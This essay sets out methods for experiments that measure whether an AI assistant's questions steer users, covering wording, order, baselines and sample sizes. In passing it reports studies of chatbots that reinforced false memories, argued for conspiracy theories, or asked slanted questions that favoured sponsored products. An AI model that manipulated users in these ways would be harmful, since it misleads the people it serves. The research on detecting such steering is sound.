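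For an assistant, logical equivalence isn't enough, because how it interprets the answers also matters. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, distinguishes two points at which the asymmetry could arise: when people work out their attitude, or when they fit that attitude to the available answers. For example, two users might both mildly dislike heavy laptops. One says yes to "Do you want a light laptop?" The other says no to "Do you want to rule out heavy laptops?" because ruling them out seems extreme. If the assistant takes these answers at face value, it will show them different laptops, so the wording can steer users without changing what they want.

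As a safeguard, experimenters can have people with opposing interests approve the variants in advance. In Utrecht, all the political parties, the builder of the tool and the council presidium approved the experimental versions. An experimenter testing a shopping assistant could ask competing manufacturers to do the same.

Researchers can detect steering without deciding whether two questions are equivalent, but they need to consider equivalence when they interpret the result. If "light" and "not heavy" lead people to buy different laptops, the choice depends on wording that most users would consider irrelevant. If one version also mentions that thin laptops tend to overheat, the difference in purchases may show that people made good use of that fact.

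### Changing the order

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half were asked about Clinton first, and half about Gore first. Among people asked about him first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore, a gap of 18 points. Among people asked about him second, 57% said yes for Clinton and 60% for Gore, a gap of 3 points. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) compares this with a 1995 poll about Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, in which the gap grew from 21 points to 31 when each man came second. A researcher who swaps the order of two questions therefore can't assume that the answers will become more alike.

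Wang and Busemeyer looked for a pattern in such results and derived one called the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". It concerns the share of people who give different answers to two yes-or-no questions, and it says that this share should be the same in both orders. Here are the numbers of people behind the Clinton and Gore percentages, leaving out those who answered neither yes nor no:

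| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 219 | 243 |
| Yes for Clinton, no for Gore | 20 | 11 |
| No for Clinton, yes for Gore | 79 | 86 |
| No to both | 129 | 92 |
| Total | 447 | 432 |
| Share giving different answers | 99 of 447 (22.1%) | 97 of 432 (22.5%) |

The share saying yes to both went from 49% to 56%, but the share giving different answers hardly changed. This poll alone is a weak test, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 22.1% and 22.5% extends more than 5 points in each direction. In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality in 72 datasets, mostly national surveys, and found strong support for it.

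The equality comes from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum physics. Inside Science reports that Wang's team does not claim the brain is a quantum computer. In the model, a person's opinion is an arrow of length 1. Answering a question projects the arrow onto the directions that stand for that answer, and the squared length of the projection is the probability of giving it. Write A for the projection for "yes" to one question, B for "yes" to the other, and 1 − A and 1 − B for "no". Projecting twice in a row onto the same directions changes nothing, so AA = A. If question A comes first, the probability of different answers depends on this expression:

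A(1 − B)A + (1 − A)B(1 − A) = A + B − AB − BA

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the probability is the same in both orders.

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) proves that a much simpler process can also produce the equality. Suppose 50% of people would say yes for Clinton and 70% for Gore if each came first. If 20% of people repeat their first answer and the rest answer the second question as if it had come first, yes answers rise to 54% for Clinton when he comes second and fall to 66% for Gore when he does. Only the 80% who don't repeat themselves can give different answers to the two questions, and half of them do in either order, so 40% of all people give different answers both times.

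Wang and colleagues rejected a version of this explanation because it predicts larger order effects when the two questions would get very different answers if each were asked first, and they found almost no such relationship. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* responds with a class of models in which people repeat their choices. The equality can help an experimenter whichever explanation is right.

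A violation of the equality suggests that something besides the first answer affected the second. In a 1999 poll about whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, 34% of people gave different answers when Rose came first and 19% when Jackson did. Interviewers read out background on each player before asking about him, so people had new information as well as their first answer in mind when they answered the second question. The equality also failed in a survey that had a third question between the two, according to Inside Science.

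Suppose an assistant asks users whether they need a touchscreen and whether they need a long battery life. If the equality fails, a researcher should look at what came between the two questions, such as a comment on the first answer or an explanation of what touchscreens cost. Even if the equality holds, the order may have changed many people's answers, and perhaps what they bought.

Kang applied the test to a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using the probabilities the model assigned to each answer in place of the variation in answers across survey respondents. For 17 of 18 pairs of questions, the model gave nearly all the probability to one answer to each question. The same was true for 7 of 8 pairs when it was told to answer as a survey respondent. The chance of different answers is then close to either 0 or 100% in each order, so the equality holds almost exactly or fails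 completely. Several test results also depended on which label stood for "yes". Because Kang tested a model as the respondent, the results don't show how users react to an assistant's questions. They are a reason for caution about using simulated users in experiments on order, since a simulated population that always gives the same answer can't reproduce the mix of answers in a real one.

### Choosing what to ask about

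An assistant can change its recommendation just by asking about different things, even if the user always answers truthfully. Suppose a user wants a laptop that is light, quiet and cheap and has a big screen. One model is light and quiet, and another is cheap and has a big screen. If the assistant asks about weight, noise and price, the light and quiet model meets two of the three wishes. If it asks about weight, price and screen size, the cheap model with the big screen does.

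Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, measured how much the choice of statements affected the results of a Belgian voting advice tool. They had 1,000 citizens' opinions on the 50 statements that the tool's builders had shortlisted. A computer drew 500,000 random sets of 36 statements and worked out which party each person would have matched under each set. With the same opinions, the share of people matched with the Christian Democrats and their allies ranged from 5% to 32%, and the share matched with the liberals ranged from 0.3% to 23%.

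Those are the most extreme results among half a million. The Christian Democrats averaged 16%, and about 95% of the sets put them between 8% and 24%. That is still a threefold range, even though political scientists had balanced the 50 statements across topics and between left and right. The choice of questions probably matters even more when an assistant asks only three or four. Walgrave and colleagues also mention a comparison of two real Dutch tools, in which only 43% of people who used both got the same advice. But those tools may have differed in how they matched people to parties as well as in what they asked.

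Because the opinions were fixed, the simulation isolates the effect of selection on recommendations, but it can't show whether anyone would have voted differently. Testing that would require randomly assigning users to different sets of questions and recording their votes. Those votes would also reflect any effect of the questions on what people care about. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, for example, describes a December 2008 poll in which 88% of Americans who had just rated President Bush's performance were dissatisfied with how things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who hadn't.

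### A chatbot that asked leading questions

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment on a chatbot whose questions contained false information. The researchers showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Participants in three of the four arms then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about it, five of which were misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera where the robbers had left their car, although the robbers had come on foot.

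One arm answered these questions in a written survey, and another answered them for a chatbot that simply asked them in turn. In the third, a language model also replied to each answer, with instructions to agree with it and reinforce it. If someone said there had been a camera, the chatbot might confirm this and praise their attention to detail. The fourth arm skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test, and they took it again a week later. The table shows how often people had false memories on the five misleading points:

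| Arm | Right away | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that replied to answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the immediate difference of almost 10 points between them comes from the replies. With about 50 people per arm, that difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The difference between the survey and the scripted chatbot could easily be due to chance. People who skipped the questions had the fewest false memories, but they had been neither misled nor questioned before the test. An additional arm that answered 25 neutral questions would have separated the effect of being misled from the effect of being questioned.

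Chan and colleagues emphasize that the false memories in the arm with the replying chatbot remained after a week. But false memories nearly doubled in the arm that had skipped the questions, so the gap between the two arms shrank from 26 points to 16. The experimenters could do this follow-up because they had kept track of each participant's original arm.

The study is early evidence because it used a small sample and a chatbot instructed to reinforce mistakes, and it seems to have no published replication with newer models. It also measured what people remembered rather than what they chose. An assistant could influence a purchase in a similar way by asking "How often did your old laptop's battery fail?" when the user hasn't mentioned any failures. To test this, an experimenter could randomly replace that question with "Did the battery ever fail?" and compare what people buy.

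### When the assistant adapts its questions

The experiments so far used questions written in advance. An AI assistant usually chooses its next question based on the last answer, so two users in the same arm may have quite different conversations. The experimenter therefore has to randomly assign each user to a question policy. Under one policy, the assistant might first ask about the user's budget, and under the other, what the laptop is for. In both, it could then ask whatever seems useful. The experimenter compares the final choices of everyone assigned to each policy, whatever the assistant went on to ask them.

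*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) uses this approach in a different setting. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the conversation began with their description of it. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. In the last of four studies, they also randomly assigned one of four language models. The chatbot could respond to each person's views, but the researchers could still attribute a difference in average belief between the arms to the instructions or the model.

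A result like this shows that the policy made a difference, but not which question was responsible. Looking only at the users who got a particular question can be badly misleading. Say each arm has 1,000 users, of whom 300 travel a lot, and the assistant asks about battery life whenever someone mentions travel. In the arm that opens with "What will you use it for?", all 300 mention it. In the arm that opens with "What's your budget?", only the 100 most frequent travelers do. Suppose the opening question has no effect on what anyone buys, and in both arms 90 of the 100 most frequent travelers and 100 of the other 200 buy a light laptop. Among users who got the battery question, 63% buy a light laptop in the first arm and 90% in the second, a 27-point difference that comes entirely from which travelers got the question.

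To learn the effect of the battery question itself, the experimenter can randomize a second time when the assistant is about to ask it, so that only half of those users get it. If the assistant already chooses some questions at random and records the probabilities, analysts can reweight the logs instead. The policy can also affect how many questions a user answers, so comparing only people who finished the conversation creates the same problem. If the developer updates the model halfway through, the experiment is no longer testing the same two policies.

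### How many people the experiment needs

Small effects require very large experiments. If the shares choosing an option in the two arms are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed per arm is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that if the effect is real and of this size, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it. For 50% against 55%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per arm. Other cases work the same way:

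| Shares in the two arms | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 95 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,000 |

The formula squares the difference, so detecting an effect one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many people. A company with millions of users can run the largest of these experiments in a day, but most academic researchers can't. Detecting an effect of 5 points among inexperienced buyers requires 1,560 of them in each arm.

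The sample size also determines which effects a null result can rule out. If each arm has 1,560 people and exactly half of each arm buys the cheaper laptop, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to 3.5 percentage points. This result rules out a 5-point average effect but not a 2-point one, which would change 20,000 purchases per million users.

Testing more variants requires more participants. Five questions can be ordered in 120 ways, and giving each order its own arm of 1,560 people would take 187,200 people. A design that needs fewer people shuffles the questions separately for each user and then compares users by which question came first, so there are five groups instead of 120.

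Experimenters can also get more precise estimates by measuring people's preferences before the conversation and adjusting for them. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) tested such designs by rerunning six classic political science experiments with 13,163 people, and recommend the designs for most survey experiments. Steering experiments may be an exception. If users form their preferences while answering the assistant's questions, rating six laptops beforehand could create the preference that those questions would otherwise have influenced.

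### Steering that every variant shares

If 60% of users buy the cheaper laptop after one question and 50% do after another, the experiment doesn't show whether the first question pushed people toward the cheaper laptop or the second pushed them away from it.

A difference of zero is harder to interpret. Suppose both variants first ask about money, one with "What's your budget?" and the other with "How much would you like to spend?", and 60% of each arm buys the cheaper laptop. It may be that neither question steers anyone, or that any mention of money doubles the share who buy the cheaper laptop, from 30% to 60%. The experiment would give the same result in both cases, and neither a larger sample nor ten more ways of asking about money would distinguish them. To detect an effect that all the variants share, the experimenter needs an arm without it, such as one in which the assistant asks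 nothing.

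## Comparing with people who were asked nothing

An arm that gets no question can reveal an influence that every wording shares. In *When Questions Change Behavior*, Levav and Fitzsimons (2006) gave 99 students a survey about their eating habits. The last question asked some students how likely they were to eat fatty food in the coming week, and others how likely they were not to eat it. A third group answered a question about orange drinks instead. About an hour later, the students chose between chocolate-chip cookies and rice cakes. The cookies were chosen by 65% of the first group, 68% of the second and 92% of the third. Both questions about fatty food thus lowered the share choosing cookies by roughly 25 percentage points, but an experiment with only those two wordings would have found almost no difference. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain (for the first wording,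 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 49 points).

Even when two arms differ, it can be hard to tell which one influenced people. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked to an AI agent, and others answered nearly identical questions on a form. Those who talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful than those who used the form. Nepal and colleagues think this is most likely because the agent kept pressing people to decide. But the trial had no group that was asked nothing, so it's also possible that both formats reduced people's doubts and the form reduced them more.

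Some experiments have a partial substitute for a no-question arm. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) had a language model question simulated shoppers. A separate recommender, which didn't know who the sponsor was, then picked one of two products. Li ran every case twice, so that each product was the sponsored one in turn. The recommender picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question, and 70% of the time when the questioner was told to ask about that product's main strength and leave out its rival's.

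With no question, the recommender would have had the same information in both runs of a case and would have picked the same product, which was the sponsored one in only one of the runs. One shopper in five could afford neither product, so the recommender would also have picked the sponsored product in 40% of runs. The slanted question therefore favored the sponsor even compared with asking nothing. Whether it left shoppers worse off than asking nothing is unknown. It lowered an invented score for how well the product suited them by 0.055 compared with the neutral question, but a recommender with no answers would have made mistakes too.

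### What "asked nothing" can mean

Suppose an assistant asks laptop buyers "What's your budget?" and then recommends a laptop, and 60% of everyone assigned to it buys the cheaper of two models. Researchers could compare this with any of four versions that ask nothing (the numbers are invented):

| What the comparison arm gets | Share buying the cheaper laptop | Estimated effect of the assistant that asks |
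|---|---|---|
| An immediate recommendation of the best seller, which is the expensive model | 35% | +25 points |
| A recommendation based on past purchases | 55% | +5 points |
| A list of both laptops with no recommendation | 48% | +12 points |
| No assistant, only the shop's search page | 68% | −8 points |

All four estimates could come from well-run experiments, so researchers should choose the comparison before they see any results.

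The first estimate depends heavily on which laptop the assistant recommends by default. If the assistant recommended the cheaper laptop to everyone in the comparison arm, perhaps 80% would buy it, and the same budget question would appear to lower its sales by 20 points. One remedy is to randomize which laptop the assistant recommends to each person in that arm.

Comparing with recommendations based on past purchases shows what the question adds to what the company already knows. New customers have no purchase history, so the experimenter has to decide what to show them. Earlier questions may also have influenced past purchases. If the assistant asked someone about their budget last month and they bought a cheap tablet as a result, a recommendation based on that tablet still reflects the budget question.

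If the people who were asked nothing see a list of every option, the comparison measures the combined effect of the question and the narrowing that follows it. This works well with two laptops, but with two hundred, most people will look at only the first few, so the laptops listed first become the defaults.

The broadest comparison is with no assistant. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared an AI shopping assistant with a search interface. According to Li's summary, the two experiments had 2,012 participants, and a persuasive assistant substantially increased how often people chose ebooks that the researchers had randomly selected as sponsored. This result is useful for deciding whether a shop should have such an assistant, but the assistant's arguments could produce a difference like this even if its questions had no effect.

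A fifth kind of comparison arm answers questions about something else, as Levav and Fitzsimons's third group did. In *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2019) had two arms answer 102 questions about health habits such as exercise and snacking, while a control arm answered just as many about shopping, so the effort of filling in a long questionnaire couldn't explain a difference between the arms. Four weeks later, the two health arms together reported somewhat healthier habits than the control arm. But one of them had also read a message urging people to make healthy choices, and the arm that got only the questions didn't differ significantly from the control arm.

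### How much asking alone changes behavior

Asking people about a behavior can change whether they later do it, which psychologists call the question-behavior effect. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) reported a well-known example in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, a study of more than 40,000 consumers, some of whom had been asked when their household would next buy a new car. Within six months, 3.3% of those asked had bought a car, compared with 2.4% of those not asked, according to *Asking Questions Can Change Choice Behavior* (Fitzsimons and Williams, 2000). That is an increase of more than a third, but only 9 extra buyers per 1,000 people. Repeated asking made people who didn't much intend to buy less likely to do so.

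Smaller experiments have found much larger effects. In a 1980 study by Steven Sherman, which Fitzsimons and Williams also describe, callers asked people to volunteer three hours for a cancer charity. Among people who had earlier predicted whether they would agree, 14 of 45 did, compared with 2 of 46 among people who had made no prediction.

Reviews that combine many studies express the effect as a standardized difference, d, which is the difference between the arms divided by how much people vary. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common conversion multiplies the odds by e^(1.81d). The last column of this table uses it to show what each estimate would mean for something that half of people would do without being asked:

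| Evidence | d (95% confidence interval) | Share doing it after being asked |
|---|---|---|
| 116 tests, many kinds of behavior | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) | 61% |
| The same tests, corrected for missing studies | 0.15 (0.08 to 0.21) | 57% |
| 43 randomized health trials | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) | 53% |
| The 6 preregistered trials among them | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 49% |

The first two rows come from *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015), and the other two from *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020).

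The estimates differ partly because the reviews included different studies. Wood and colleagues covered purchases, voluntary work and other behavior as well as health, and many of their studies tested students in laboratories. The average effect was 0.38 in the laboratory and 0.17 outside it, and 0.31 for students and 0.12 for other people. In a commentary on that review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) point out that it also included studies without random assignment and didn't formally assess the risk of bias. They had earlier found an effect of only 0.09 in 33 randomized health trials. When they sorted those trials by Wood and colleagues' definition of health behavior, the figure rose to 0.14, about half the 0.29 that Wood and colleagues found.

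Unpublished results are another likely reason. Researchers often add a no-question arm to a study designed for another purpose, and Rodrigues and colleagues note that such an arm may go unreported if it shows no effect. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, makes it harder to leave out such results. The average effect was 0.09 in the 37 health trials without preregistration and slightly below zero in the six with it, which had about 59,000 participants.

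Miles and colleagues still conclude that the effect is real, though small and inconsistent. In their favor, the 22 trials with the lower risk of bias showed an effect of 0.07 and the others only 0.03, whereas we'd expect the reverse if poor methods had created the effect. Chance doesn't explain about 54% of the variation between trials, so 0.06 is an average over questions that probably had effects of different sizes. But the preregistered trials are a good reason to doubt that asking someone about a health habit usually changes it.

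None of these numbers transfers directly to an assistant. Wood and colleagues found an average effect of 0.34 for consumer behavior, and the effect was larger when the behavior followed the question sooner. An assistant's user often chooses within minutes. But most users aren't students in a laboratory, and most of the studies measured whether people did something at all, such as getting a vaccination, whereas an assistant's question usually concerns which of several things to buy.

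General questions can also affect which brand people choose. In *The Mere-Measurement Effect*, Morwitz and Fitzsimons (2004) asked students how likely they were to try a Canadian candy bar, without naming a brand. Students who were asked were more likely than those who weren't to choose a brand they had been led to think about if they liked it, and less likely if they disliked it. Similarly, according to Fitzsimons and Williams, asking Saab owners about buying a car made them more likely to buy another Saab, while asking people without a car made them more likely to buy a popular brand such as Ford. An average over all buyers could hide both changes.

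It also isn't clear that asking a question matters. Rodrigues and colleagues say the key test for public health is whether a questionnaire does more than a simple reminder. For an assistant that sells laptops, the equivalent would be an arm in which it says "Our laptops cost between $400 and $1,500" and asks nothing. If users in that arm buy as many cheap laptops as users who are asked "What's your budget?", then mentioning money is enough to produce the effect.

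### When the baseline has been asked too

To find out whether a question affects Saab owners differently, a researcher needs to know who owns a Saab. Sales records would show that, but tastes are harder to look up. If the researcher asks everyone about their tastes before the experiment starts, the comparison group will no longer be people who were asked nothing.

The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a way to measure this problem in 1949. His four-group design randomizes two things at once: whether people get the treatment, and whether they take a test beforehand. Here is an invented version with 400 laptop buyers in each group. The treatment is an assistant that asks about budget, and the test beforehand has people rate the two laptops. The percentages show who buys the cheaper one:

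| | Assistant asks about budget | Assistant asks nothing | Effect of the budget question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the laptops first | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| Rated nothing | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

Among people who got no budget question, rating the laptops raised the share buying the cheaper one from 40% to 50%. Perhaps it made them notice the prices. The budget question then had less left to do, and its effect was 5 points, compared with 20 for people who had rated nothing. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

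(55 − 50) − (60 − 40) = −15 points

The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects runs from about −25 to −5, so the difference is probably not due to chance. An experimenter who had everyone rate the laptops first would have seen only the top row, where the interval runs from −2 to 12, and might have concluded that the question made no difference. Ordinary customers don't rate laptops before they talk to an assistant, so the 20-point effect applies to them.

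McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, looked for studies outside the laboratory that had used this design and measured behavior. They found only ten, with little evidence of interactions. The clearest case was a Norwegian study of training for peer sex education. Six months later, these shares of sexually experienced students reported using a condom the last time they had sex:

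| | Training | No training | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled in a questionnaire first | 51 of 73 (70%) | 76 of 148 (51%) | +19 points |
| No questionnaire | 21 of 49 (43%) | 69 of 133 (52%) | −9 points |

The training appeared to help only students who had first answered 80 questions. The interaction was about 28 points, with an interval from roughly 7 to 49. But these students were a subgroup of the sample, the groups seem to have lost participants at different rates, and the pattern was no longer statistically significant after a year.

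A study of cervical cancer screening among Cherokee women found a difference in the opposite direction. Health education raised reported attendance by 6 points among women who had been interviewed first and by 13 among those who hadn't, though this difference could easily be due to chance. McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there were too few good studies to say whether such interactions exist. If they do, they may strengthen a treatment in one setting and weaken it in another, so researchers can't correct for them with a standard adjustment.

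The problem is worse when only one arm answers the extra questions. Miles, Elbourne and colleagues (2018), in *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, warn that this often happens in trials of health apps, which need to question their users to tailor advice. Any difference from the control arm then combines the effects of the advice and the questioning.

To detect an interaction as large as the effect in a two-arm experiment, with the same power, the four-group design needs about four times as many people in total. It is often simpler to ask nobody anything beforehand, since random assignment already makes the arms comparable, and to use purchase records for any further detail.

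### Reading a null result

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which advice that seemed persuasive made no detectable difference. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or decide without advice.

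People found the AI's advice more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 standard deviations. But average donations were £25.80 with the AI, £28.30 with a human adviser and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

The confidence interval shows what this result rules out. The difference between AI advice and no advice is −£4.60, and the reported test statistic is t = −1.59, so the standard error is 4.60 / 1.59, or about £2.89. The 95% interval is therefore:

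−4.60 ± 1.97 × 2.89 = −£10.30 to +£1.10

The data are compatible with AI advice changing the average donation by anything from a drop of about £10 to a rise of about £1. A drop of £5 would be a sixth of what people gave without advice, which would matter to a charity if such advice reached millions of donors. In standardized units, the interval runs from about −0.43 to 0.05, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop as large as Wood and colleagues' 0.24.

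Maier and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 2.37 in favor of no difference. This means the data are 2.37 times as likely if the advice had no effect as they are under a particular alternative. Under that alternative, there is a 50% chance that the effect is larger than 0.71 standard deviations (about £17 here) in either direction. The Bayes factor is therefore weak evidence against an alternative in which large effects are likely, and it provides little evidence about whether there was a small effect.

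To show that an influence is negligible, an experimenter should decide in advance what range counts as negligible and then check that the whole interval falls inside it. If the limit were £5 in either direction, this experiment wouldn't meet it. Four times as many participants would make the interval about half as wide. The six preregistered health trials give a more informative null result, because their interval of −0.07 to 0.04 excludes an average effect of even 0.06. Particular questions could still have larger effects.

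Another problem with the no-advice comparison is that people in both advice arms first stated how much they were thinking of giving, and people in the control arm didn't. If stating an amount made people give £5 more and the AI's advice made them give £9.60 less, the result would be the same −£4.60. A fourth arm that stated an amount and then got no advice would separate the two effects. Comparing the AI with the human adviser avoids most of this difficulty, since both arms stated an amount first. But only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they were talking to one.

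The advisers may also have pushed too gently to change much. When the researchers asked the AI directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, it named an amount in 64% of cases, and the average was only £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. It also affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot instructed to change people's minds had a much clearer effect. Each of 53 participants discussed some moral scenarios with that chatbot and others with a control agent. Their judgments shifted by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations after talking with the chatbot and did not change after talking with the control agent. The participants had no money at stake when they changed a rating, though, whereas the donors did. The participants had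 also rated every scenario beforehand, so the study can't show how the chatbot would affect people who hadn't.

Maier and colleagues tested the combined effect of an AI adviser that could share facts about malaria nets, suggest donation amounts, offer reassurance and ask questions in the same conversation. Its questions might have raised donations while its reassurance lowered them. Finding out would require comparing it with an otherwise identical adviser that asks no questions.

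## Separating the effect of asking from the effect of using the answers

An assistant that asks no questions knows less about the person it is advising. Suppose 46% of buyers choose the cheaper of two laptops when an assistant asks about their budget, and 30% do when it doesn't. The question may have made buyers think about money, or the assistant may have learned from their answers who couldn't afford the expensive model. In the second case, much of the 16-point difference could come from people getting a laptop that suits them better. Comparing the two groups measures the total difference, but not how much of it came from each cause.

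The effect of asking is how the questions change a user's choice when the assistant ignores the answers. The effect of using the answers is how tailoring the recommendation to them changes that choice. Narrowing the options is part of the second effect, but asking alone can change what people want or how carefully they check.

### An experiment with planted mistakes

In *Is That Clear?*, Chengbo Zheng and colleagues planted mistakes in an assistant's recommendations to see whether questions affect how people check them. They wrote six scenarios: buying earbuds, a smart lock or a car, renting an apartment, planning a trip to New York, and arranging a group dinner. Each of the 180 participants worked through three. Every scenario involved three smaller decisions, each with a stated requirement and a choice left to taste. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, and whether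 to install it yourself or have someone else do it was a matter of taste.

Half the participants got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their tastes, covering two of the three smaller decisions. The researchers had prepared all the paragraphs in advance. If the assistant had asked about a decision, participants saw a paragraph that matched their answer. Otherwise, the software picked one of the two tastes at random.

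Each person saw three recommendations. One met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. The faulty recommendations still respected what people had said they wanted. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might read that they could, but that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive.

Participants then either accepted the recommendation unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed:

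| Recommendations accepted unchanged | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46% | 60% |
| Without a fault | 61% | 76% |
| With a fault | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions accepted faulty recommendations 60% of the time when the fault was in a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% of the time when it was in the other topic.

People who had answered questions also spent less time on the recommendation. They reviewed it for 55 seconds on average, compared with 81 seconds in the other arm, and then took 60 seconds instead of 81 to give their verdict. They reviewed faster even when the recommendation had no fault (53 seconds against 76), so the difference wasn't just due to others puzzling over mistakes. They also felt less need to double-check (5.1 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale).

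Trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the arms. People pointed out the fault in 30% of faulty recommendations when the assistant asked questions and 38% when it didn't. That difference was not significant either, but its rough 95% confidence interval runs from −18 to 2 percentage points, so the questions may well have made people miss more faults. Within the question arm, people pointed out 23% of the faults in topics the assistant had asked about and 37% of the others, a statistically significant difference.

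Some people accepted faults knowingly. Participants who later said they had noticed a particular fault still accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time.

The experiment can't show how much of the extra acceptance came from the questions themselves, because the two arms got different recommendations. A random pick between two tastes matches a person's own taste half the time, so without questions all three paragraphs matched in about one case in eight. With questions, two paragraphs matched by design and the third matched half the time, so all three matched in about half of cases. People should accept recommendations more often when the recommendations fit them better. Consistent with this, the share of recommendations that people wanted changed for reasons of taste fell from 19% without questions to 11% with them.

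The comparison between topics has the same problem, since paragraphs on topics the assistant asked about always matched the person's answer, while the others matched only by chance. Zheng and colleagues say their design did not aim to separate the exchange of questions from the personalized response. They suspect both mattered. Answering a question may make a topic feel settled, and a paragraph that reflects the person's own choice may look well considered. They add that people may simply have read faster because the questions had already introduced the options.

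Fit doesn't differ between the arms on topics the assistant hadn't asked about, because both arms saw a paragraph with a randomly chosen taste. People accepted these paragraphs when they were faulty 59% of the time if they had answered questions about the other two topics and 57% if they had answered none. The interval for the difference is wide, from roughly −10 to 14 points, but there is no sign that being questioned made people accept faults on every topic. The increase seems to be concentrated in the topics the assistant asked about, which we'd expect whether it came from the asking or from the better fit.

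### What ratings leave open

Researchers often judge clarifying questions by how users rate the assistant. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss a health question of their own with two assistants, in random order. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash asked a clarifying question in 8% of its first replies, while a version trained to seek context did so in 88%. People preferred the context-seeking version for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it tailored the conversation to them and understood their goals. They had no clear preference about which assistant had helped them achieve their goal or which they would use in future.

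The ratings may have risen because the answers were better or because people liked being asked. The second assistant also showed its current answer in a separate column, which may have raised the ratings too. The researchers told participants not to act on anything they read and did not measure their decisions or their health. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the group that answered questions was more satisfied but also accepted more faulty recommendations, so high ratings don't show that people are choosing well.

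People may like being asked questions even when their answers add little. In an earlier round of interviews by Sayres and colleagues, only one of ten people directly answered the context-seeking assistant's questions, and another thought they were rhetorical. Six of the ten still preferred that assistant to the ordinary model. In *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, Tix and Binsted had eight people request short documents and answer three questions about each. They were positive about the questions, but their average quality rating was 4.31 out of 5 both for drafts that used their answers and for drafts that didn't. Both groups were tiny, and the two assistants in the interviews also differed in the length of their responses.

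### Crossing asking with use

To separate the two effects, an experimenter can randomize whether the assistant asks about budget and, independently, whether its recommendation takes the user's budget into account. This resembles Solomon's four-group design, with the use of the answers as the treatment. Here are invented results, showing the share of each arm that buys the cheaper laptop:

| | Answers not used | Answers used |
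|---|---|---|
| Not asked | 30% | 38% |
| Asked | 36% | 46% |

In the top right cell, the assistant has the user's budget from another source. In the bottom left cell, it asks for the budget but makes the same recommendation it would have made without asking.

Asking raises the share by 6 points when the assistant ignores the answers and by 8 when it uses them. Using the answers raises it by 8 points when the assistant hasn't asked and by 10 when it has. The average effects and the interaction are:

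effect of asking = [(36 − 30) + (46 − 38)] / 2 = 7 points

effect of using the answers = [(38 − 30) + (46 − 36)] / 2 = 9 points

interaction = (46 − 36) − (38 − 30) = 2 points

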